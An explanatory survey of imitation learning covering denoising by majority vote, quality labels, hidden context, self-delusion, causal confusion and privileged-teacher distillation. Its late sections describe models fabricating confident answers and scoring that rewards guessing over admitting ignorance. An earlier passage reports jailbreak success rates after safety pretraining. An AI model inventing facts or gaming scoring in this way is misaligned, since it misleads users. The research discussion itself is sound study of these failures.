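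Low-temperature sampling lies between these extremes. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature $T$ of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 55% to 93%. Near zero, the policy almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the people in the records.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next move from the written moves alone, without the players' ratings. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1500, well above any player in their training games. The model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players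 in its training games.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model with the lowest cap, the chess program Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally blunder in different ways.

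The proposed explanation for the third model's result is a lack of diversity in its training data. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a careless 2000 player. Consistent with this, the recorded moves in common positions were less varied at each higher rating cap. But three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and this measure of variety can't distinguish disagreement between players from inconsistency in each player's own moves.

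Choosing the most common action can remove an error, whether one person makes it some of the time or a minority of people make it every time. In the 100 records, a clone that always takes its most likely action plays safe and earns 1.00, more than the single inconsistent expert's 0.90. If the records came from sixty people who always play safe and forty who always gamble, the same clone would only match the best of them.

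Recognising the author can also reduce the benefit of the vote. Once it is clear from the earlier moves that the player is weak, the most likely next move is whatever that player would do, including any habitual mistake.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this vote skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways to outperform the experts. They trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know the facts in advance. In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, a model that always gave its most likely answer got more than 80% right. Sampling at temperature 1 lowered its accuracy to roughly the experts' level.

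Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and the two fields are equally common. If both answer everything, a faithful clone scores 60%, the same as either of them. If each instead writes 80% of the answers in their own field and 20% in the other's, the clone scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% without lowering the temperature, because the weights $P(i \mid \text{history})$ are now higher for the expert in each question's field. In the simulations, models became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided they kept closely to their own subjects.

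Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could. Abreu and colleagues tested this by asking a model for facts that required combining one expert's knowledge with another's. The model's accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often appear together. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised its accuracy to over 60%. Writing that fact down turns the problem back into selection, because at least one expert knew each half.

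Majority voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. If 70% of people give the same wrong answer to a question and 30% give the right one, a clone that reproduces these proportions is right 30% of the time, and a majority vote is always wrong. TruthfulQA consists of questions like this, and the larger of the early models did worse on it than the smaller ones. The vote can still be right if people who know the right answer write most of the text on the subject. If the people who write about the subject share the mistake, it can't be detected from how often each answer appears, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more consistently.

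### Labelling the good text

We can label the training text by quality or behaviour and request the good label when we use the model, instead of hoping that the prompt suggests a good author. A label works like one more observed action. If 90% of Ann's sentences and 30% of Ben's are labelled good, requesting "good" triples the odds that the author is Ann rather than Ben, just as a safe choice did. The calculation is the same for numeric return labels. Unlike filtering, labelling lets the model learn facts and language from the bad text.

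Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every sentence with an automatic classifier of toxic comments, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and trained a small model with ordinary log loss. Starting each generation with the "good" marker cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Despite the paper's title, the labels came from the classifier rather than from people. The same classifier graded the results, so any toxicity it couldn't detect would have gone unnoticed in both the training data and the model's output.

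Later work used larger models and other labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on text preceded by its web address. Average scores on ten tasks improved with each of the three collections of web pages used for training, and putting a chosen address before the prompt could steer the output. Web addresses are easy to obtain as labels because nobody has to judge the pages.

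In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a warning tag scattered through the harmful passages. As the model writes, a search procedure can discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the tag. The researchers then trained the model further on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. Attempts to get harmful answers afterwards succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model that had seen the tag only in fine-tuning.

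The tag probably accounts for only part of that difference, since the comparison model had ordinary pretraining. Even without the tag, training on rewritten harmful passages, examples of refusals and moral explanations reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Training only on the safest text instead raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise a harmful request. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting such measures at the beginning of pretraining works best if the tag will steer the output, while starting partway through is safest for ordinary sampling.

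Labels can improve ability as well as safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from low to high, before each text. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on the MATH benchmark from 42.2 to 53.9. In other runs, which continued training an existing model, labelling reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading. When used without a label, those models did about as well as ordinary ones, so most of the gain came from including the label in the prompt.

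All this assumes that the labels reflect what the user wants. Random labelling errors weaken the effect of a request. If a fifth of the labels in the example were wrong, 74% of Ann's sentences and 38% of Ben's would carry the good label, and a request for it would raise Ann's weight to 66% instead of 75%. Systematic errors are worse because they teach the model to respond to the request with something other than what the user wants. For example, a grader that mistakes confidence for expertise would teach the model to sound confident when asked for quality.

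Cui and colleagues saw signs of both limits. Grades for general web pages were noisy, and labelling 15% of a mixed collection worked as well on average as labelling all of it. On one coding test, a model trained with short written critiques in place of labels scored 47.5, compared with 49.6 for ordinary training. They attribute the lower score to grading criteria designed for general text instead of code. The labels also have to vary. On carefully selected fine-tuning data, where most examples were good, the average gains were only about one or two points.

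### One reward for many people

Records from a mix of people cause more trouble for inverse reinforcement learning, which usually fits one reward to everyone. Suppose half of a group of travellers love the sea, half love the mountains, and everyone likes the city nearly as much as their favourite. All are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$.

| | Sea | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to sea lovers | 4 | 3 | 0 |
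| Value to mountain lovers | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sea lovers' choices | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Mountain lovers' choices | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% |
| All choices | 36.7% | 26.5% | 36.7% |

A single reward that fits the bottom row makes the sea and the mountains equally good and puts the city ln(36.7/26.5) ≈ 0.33 below them. No traveller has these preferences. If the whole group had to go to one place, the fitted reward would rule out the city, although the city is worth 3 on average and each of the others only 2. (This average assumes that a point means the same to both halves, which choices alone can't establish.)

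The fitted reward also depends on who is travelling. In a summer when three-quarters of the travellers are sea lovers, it is 0.33 higher for the city than for the mountains, though nobody's taste has changed.

The mistake becomes clear when an option is removed. If the mountains close, only 39% of travellers would choose the sea, because nearly all the mountain lovers would go to the city. The single reward predicts 58%.

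With several choices from each traveller, we can fit a reward to each person, or sort people into groups and fit one to each group. The sorting uses the same weights $P(i \mid \text{history})$ as the clone, so two trips to the sea are strong evidence of a sea lover. If each traveller chose only once and the records contain no names, the single reward reproduces the frequencies perfectly, and we can't detect the two groups from these records. Additional records from a season when one of the destinations was closed would reveal the groups.

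## When the expert knew something the imitator cannot see

All three methods assume that the imitator has the information the expert acted on. Suppose the expert who made the 100 choices could tell in advance whether a gamble would pay. The gamble still pays 3 on one occasion in four, so the expert gambles on those 25 occasions, plays safe on the other 75 and earns 1.50 on average. This foresight is an example of hidden context, which is anything the expert knew or saw that the imitator cannot see. Without it, the best anyone can do is to play safe every time and earn 1.00.

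- Cloning gambles on a random 25% of occasions and earns 0.94.
- Inverse reinforcement learning values the safe action at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the risky one. A greedy policy then earns 1.00, although the expert preferred the gamble whenever it was going to pay.
- A policy conditioned on a return of 3 always gambles and earns 0.75. Averaging the payoffs leads to the same mistake, because every gamble in these records paid 3.

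More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Hidden context can cause further errors when the imitator acts several times in a row, because the imitator may treat its own earlier actions as if the expert had chosen them.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

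Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box somebody opens. When the model watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

This is correct, because the expert's choice proves where the prize is.

When the model plays, it gives each box a probability of ½ and happens to draw box 1. In ordinary sampling, that choice becomes the next item in the sequence, and the model treats it like any recorded action. The same formula then gives a prize in box 1 a probability of 1, as it would have for box 2 if the model had drawn that instead. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

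The model's choice was a random draw, equally likely wherever the prize was. The expert's probabilities of 1 and 0 should therefore both be ½:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from causal inference and marks an intervention, an action that somebody sets from outside the process that normally produces it. After an intervention the model still expects a prize half the time, which is right. Once it sees an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

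$$\text{action as evidence:}\quad P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

$$\text{action as intervention:}\quad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

An imitator can update its beliefs about $\theta$, which the expert knew, by treating its own actions either as the expert's or as its own choices. The two updates differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the expert's probability of taking the action, which the second update leaves out. The imitator should learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. If it can see $\theta$, it has nothing left to infer and the two updates agree.

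### Why the imitator repeats itself

Opening a box settles the question at once, but most feedback is less conclusive. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls lever 3 and gets nothing.

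- With the pull as evidence, the weights are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for lever 3 and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each other lever. The belief in lever 3 rises from 20% to 33%.
- With the pull as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the belief in lever 3 falls to 8%.

Under the first rule, each pull multiplies the odds on its own lever by six, and a missing payoff only divides them by three. Pulling a lever therefore makes it look better even when it pays nothing. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, this imitator settled on a wrong lever twice. Treating pulls as interventions led to the best lever in all three runs. (The printed runs stick to one lever more closely than these probabilities imply, because even a convinced imitator should copy the expert's 40% of other pulls.)

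The corrected imitator chooses its next action with probability

$$\sum_\theta P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{past actions as interventions, past outcomes}).$$

Equivalently, the imitator can draw one possible $\theta$ from its current beliefs and do what the expert would do if that $\theta$ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for choosing between options of uncertain value. After the failed pull, the imitator would have an 8% chance of acting as if lever 3 were best and a 23% chance of doing so for each other lever. It keeps trying different levers while it is uncertain, and under broad conditions it comes to behave like the expert.

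### Requests as false evidence

Conditioning on a requested goal or return causes the same error. The user chooses the request without knowing $\theta$, but conditioning uses it as if it were an outcome that had already happened, which would be evidence about $\theta$.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader with private information. The trader buys a share on the one day in ten when it is about to rise, and does nothing on the other days, when it is about to fall. Every purchase in the records therefore made a profit. A clone without the trader's information can't tell the days apart, so it buys on a random tenth of them. If asked for a profit, it buys every day and loses money on nine days out of ten.

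The actor's skill can be hidden too. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. The records come from players who choose at random, so an opening diamond led to a win only a quarter of the time. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, because it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game. If it did open with a diamond, it would always play two more and win.

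### Learning the right update from corrections

Ortega and colleagues show that a sequence model can learn to distinguish evidence from intervention, without anyone programming in the distinction, if the expert is available during training.

1. Draw a task at random, such as the position of the prize, and reveal it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Let the model predict the expert's next action, draw an action from that prediction and carry it out.
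3. Ask the expert what they would have done, and compute the model's log loss on that answer.
4. Let the model predict the outcome, show it the real one, and compute the log loss as usual. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the game allows a second try. Whichever box the model opens first, the expert would open box 1 next in half of games and box 2 in the other half, so the model learns that its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. When box 1 contains a frog, the expert always chooses box 2, so the model learns to open box 2 after finding a frog in box 1.

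The procedure resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, but the error caused by hidden context remains no matter how good the model is.

Fixed records can't supply these corrections. If the model samples an action other than the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't solve the problem, because the expert in that recording may have chosen the action for a reason the model can't see. But *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proves that fixed records can be enough in principle, if there are infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations that keep returning to the same states. Real demonstrations are short, so in practice someone has to make assumptions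 about what the hidden context might be.

An imitator can also correct itself by practising without an expert. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes self-delusion. In the prize game, the model's own records show a prize in half of the boxes it opened. In the card game, its records show that it always wins after an opening diamond. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains why this works. A learner's own actions depend only on what it could see, so nothing hidden can influence both its choice and the result. The paper also points out that Go has no hidden information, which makes records of master games safe to learn from in this respect.

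### When a long history reveals the context

Sometimes the imitator can work out the hidden context during a run. For example, a person who loads a robot knows how heavy the load is, and the robot can infer the weight from how its arm responds. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) covers tasks in which the context stays fixed throughout and the imitator receives the whole history.

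On-policy training, in which the imitator learns from its own runs, can provably match the expert's average performance over a long run if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. If the imitator takes 20 steps out of 1,000 to find out how heavy the load is, its clumsy start hardly affects the average. The training can use an expert's corrections or inverse reinforcement learning with practice. Either way, the histories contain the imitator's own actions, so it learns not to treat them as clues to the context.

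Cloning on the same histories works in some cases and not in others. Swamy and colleagues tested it on a task with five levers, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. A small change in either rate could switch the clone from matching the expert to repeating its first choice, which is right only one time in five, for 2,000 steps.

The earlier lever example shows where such a boundary comes from. An imitator that assigns near-certainty to a wrong lever pulls it 60% of the time and the best one 10%. Its own pulls add (0.6 − 0.1) × ln 6 ≈ 0.90 per step to the log odds in favour of the wrong lever, while the payoffs subtract only 0.38, so the error grows. If the best lever paid more than about 86% of the time and the others less than 14%, the payoffs would outweigh the pulls and the imitator would recover.

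A less reliable expert would also help, because its records would look more like the imitator's own runs. If the expert pulled the best lever 40% of the time and each other lever 15%, the boundary would fall to about 73%. Then, with the original payoffs, a clone would eventually find the best lever. Swamy and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments.

On simulated control tasks, the on-policy methods used the history to identify the context, while cloning did worse with the history than without it. Driving researchers had long noticed that cars driven by cloned policies repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Several methods try to prevent this using only recorded data, but Swamy and colleagues prove that a general guarantee requires practice in the environment.

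### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians.

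Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds at a time and the records contain 20 frames a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets only two frames wrong per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. When the network drives, however, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car never stops.

A sign of this kind of causal confusion is that adding an input improves the predictions but makes the behaviour worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the extra input lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score. They also cite an earlier driving experiment that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that was not.

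| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out records (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Their remedy first trains a single network to work with any selection of inputs, by hiding a random selection at each training step. Each selection then gives one candidate policy. They pick the best candidate by asking the expert about situations in which the candidates disagree, or by running some of them and comparing returns. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, because the answers only had to decide between existing candidates. The method needs inputs that split into meaningful parts, and raw camera pixels don't.

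Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate fault. Swamy and colleagues classify it as covariate shift, the mismatch between the expert's states and the imitator's. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes the dispute and calls the problem a persistent hazard however it is classified. Its examples include cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and robots that link actions to a camera's position and ignore the instruction. Asking the expert again is a general but burdensome remedy, and the other fixes have each been specific to one case.

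### Records with a hidden common cause

Hidden context can make imitation impossible even for a single decision. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of drones filming traffic from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver was responding to.

In a simplified version, the road situation and the tail light each have two possible values, and neither helps to predict the other. The right choice is to accelerate if the values match and not otherwise. The expert always chooses correctly and earns 1. An imitator who sees only the road finds that the expert accelerated half the time in either situation. A perfect clone therefore accelerates at random half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

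Zhang and colleagues devised a two-step test for when this can happen, using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the driving graph, arrows run from the road situation and the tail light to the driver's action, and from all three to the reward.

1. Erase the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set of variables that the imitator can see and that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward.

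If such a set exists, an imitator that copies the expert's action probabilities given the variables in it earns the same reward as the expert. If none exists, the graph alone can't guarantee that imitation will succeed, though the frequencies in the records sometimes still make it possible.

Here, the path from the action back to the tail light and on to the reward stays open because the imitator can't see the light. If the light influences the driver but makes no difference to how good the action is, there is no arrow from the light to the reward, and the road situation blocks the remaining paths. The clone still can't predict each action, but it gets as much reward as the expert. Missing information can therefore lower the clone's reward only if it affects the reward by a route other than the action.

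An imitator can sometimes match an expert without perceiving everything the expert does. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and an imitator with no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine when a horn sounds, so an imitator with cameras on every side can work out when a horn sounds and match the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5 against the driver's 1.

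When the imitator must take several actions in a row, Kumor and colleagues apply the test to the last action first and work backwards, assuming that the imitator will take all the later actions. Checking each action against the expert's original behaviour isn't enough, because the expert's later actions may depend on information the imitator lacks. But a later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake irrelevant.

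*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. If something is known about the form of the reward, the imitator may be able to outperform the expert consistently.

Some hidden causes are also unknown to the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline fares. The experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the records omit. The recorded fares also vary with operating costs that the experts didn't know when they set the margins. These costs affect both the recent history and the current fare, so a clone learns to reproduce their effect as if the experts had intended it.

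If the influence of such noise $u$ fades within $k$ steps, the history up to $k$ steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, is unrelated to the noise in the current action. Shao and colleagues therefore look for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

The method works only if the noise is added to the intended action and at least an upper limit for $k$ is known. It becomes less precise as $k$ grows, because older history predicts the present less well.

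Different tests detect the three faults.

| Fault | Test | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | Choose the first action at random, then compare the outcome the model predicts with what actually happens | Corrections from the expert, or practice |
| Causal confusion | Remove an input, retrain, and run both versions | A few questions to the expert, or trial runs |
| Hidden common cause of action and reward | Ask the expert what they used, since the records may not show it | Record the missing information or a substitute for it |

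### A teacher who has seen the solution

Developers of language models now create hidden context on purpose. On-policy self-distillation works like ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the same model is both student and teacher, and is given a worked solution along with the problem only when it acts as the teacher. This avoids the need for a larger model as the teacher, but the teacher's predictions depend on a solution that the student will not have.

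Let $z$ be what the student sees (the problem and the attempt so far) and $R$ the solution. The teacher's distribution over the next token, $q(\cdot \mid z, R)$, can change with $R$, but the student has to use the same distribution $p(\cdot \mid z)$ for every solution compatible with $z$. If $\bar q$ is the teacher's average over those solutions, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p).$$

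Training can reduce the second part to zero by making $p$ equal to $\bar q$. The first part doesn't depend on the student. It is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given what the student sees, so it measures how much the teacher's choice of token reveals about the solution.

If the teacher knows which of two boxes has the prize, its probabilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A student without that knowledge does best with (½, ½), which leaves a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the teacher gives the right box only 0.9, the remaining loss is 0.37. On average, the student's distribution is at least as spread out as the teacher's, so this kind of training can make a student less confident. In mathematics, the solution follows from the problem, so a strong enough student could work it out. The loss is irreducible only for the parts of the solution that the student can't infer.

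Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the teacher's advantage depends on the solution. They cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the model continue, giving it different extra information each time. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

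| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B | Successful attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37 | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| The full solution | 77 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| The final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| An unrelated solution | 32 | 37 | 91 | 93 |

The teacher's advantage is large on attempts that were going to fail and small on those that were going to succeed. In training, only about 30% of the student's attempts reached a correct answer, so most of the supervision came at points where the teacher relied on something the student couldn't see.

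The proposed remedy, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and checks the final answers. It trains the student only along the shortest correct attempt and skips problems with no correct attempt. The teacher receives another of the model's own attempts, usually one that failed the check, instead of a written solution. The table gives the average gain over the original model, in percentage points, on three mathematics competitions.

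| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation with written solutions | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |
| Reinforcement learning from the same answer checks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The decline in the first row depends partly on how long training lasts, so it may not be a limit on the whole approach. In a second comparison, ordinary self-distillation trained on 12,800 problems and gained 3.74 points at 4B and 2.16 at 8B. OASIS matched it at 4B and scored about one point higher at 8B. OASIS used no written solutions and trained on only about 3,200 problems, but it had to generate four times as many attempts. Most of these scores come from single training runs.

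Irreducible loss also can't fully explain the decline. The solution helped the 4B model less than the 1.7B model, so the larger student missed less by not seeing it, but its teacher also had less to pass on. Much of what the student learns may have little to do with the solution. At 1.7B, 55% of the difference between teacher and student came from the prompt template that switches on the model's thinking mode, and only 30% came from the content of the solution.

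If the imitator could obtain the missing information itself, it may be better to teach it to do so. In *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the part of a picture that answers a question, and the student sees the whole picture. That part typically takes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but students trained with four published methods of this kind used it on only 7% to 59%. The teacher never needed to zoom, so its answers contained no examples of looking for evidence.

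Dai and colleagues reward the student for zooming in on the region the teacher saw, and train it to zoom when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Compared with ordinary distillation from the same kind of teacher, this raised average accuracy on six tests by 5.5 points for a four-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for a nine-billion-parameter one.

### Do better-informed writers teach a model to invent facts?

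The people who write example answers for a language model often know facts that the model hasn't learned. According to one common explanation of fabrication, training on these answers teaches the model to make claims it has no basis for.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate writers who always name the author of a scientific paper when asked, but it can only narrow the author down to ten equally likely people. It minimises its log loss by giving each name a probability of 10% and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no writer ever said it. The model then names the wrong person nine times in ten, in the same confident style as the writers.

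Self-delusion can then make the error worse. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text, and in the training data a name in that position was written by someone who knew who the author was. The model therefore treats its guess as evidence of who the author is and writes the rest of the answer to fit.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested student models whose teachers had extra information. The students answered yes to false claims about pictures 14 to 28 points more often than the original model. They were also much less likely to decline to answer when the researchers masked the relevant part of the picture, because they had learned the teacher's confidence without access to the evidence behind it.

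*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that learned from a teacher that could see a worked solution, and then referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its own prompt. Zhang's remedy uses a teacher that sees only the first half of the solution, and adds a scaled-down version of the change that seeing the second half would make. This reduced such leaks by 21.7%, so most remained.

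These results support the claim that imitation can transfer confidence without the knowledge behind it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because neither study trained a model on written facts it lacked and then counted how often it made up facts elsewhere. Both studies also trained on a teacher's probabilities at every token, which may convey confidence more strongly than written examples do.

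One reply is that demonstrations can teach the missing facts. The model may learn the right authors for papers in the training set, so any harm would be limited to other papers. A teacher that knows more than the student can also be useful. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher information from a stronger model's successful attempts at tasks such as planning trips and serving customers. They trained teacher and student together and penalised the teacher for moving too far from what the student would do. The student learned to act without the extra information, and did better than models trained by the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So the harm depends on whether the student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour from what it sees.

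The theory also suggests including in the prompt any document the writer used, which removes that part of the hidden context. The example answer can admit uncertainty about facts that the model can't get from the prompt or from memory. This uncertainty has to reflect what the model doesn't know, which may be very different from what the writer doesn't know.

Training on the model's own answers can correct both steps, but only if the scoring doesn't favour guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing among the ten authors earns 0.1 on average, which is more than the model gets for saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages −0.8, so the model does better to say it doesn't know.
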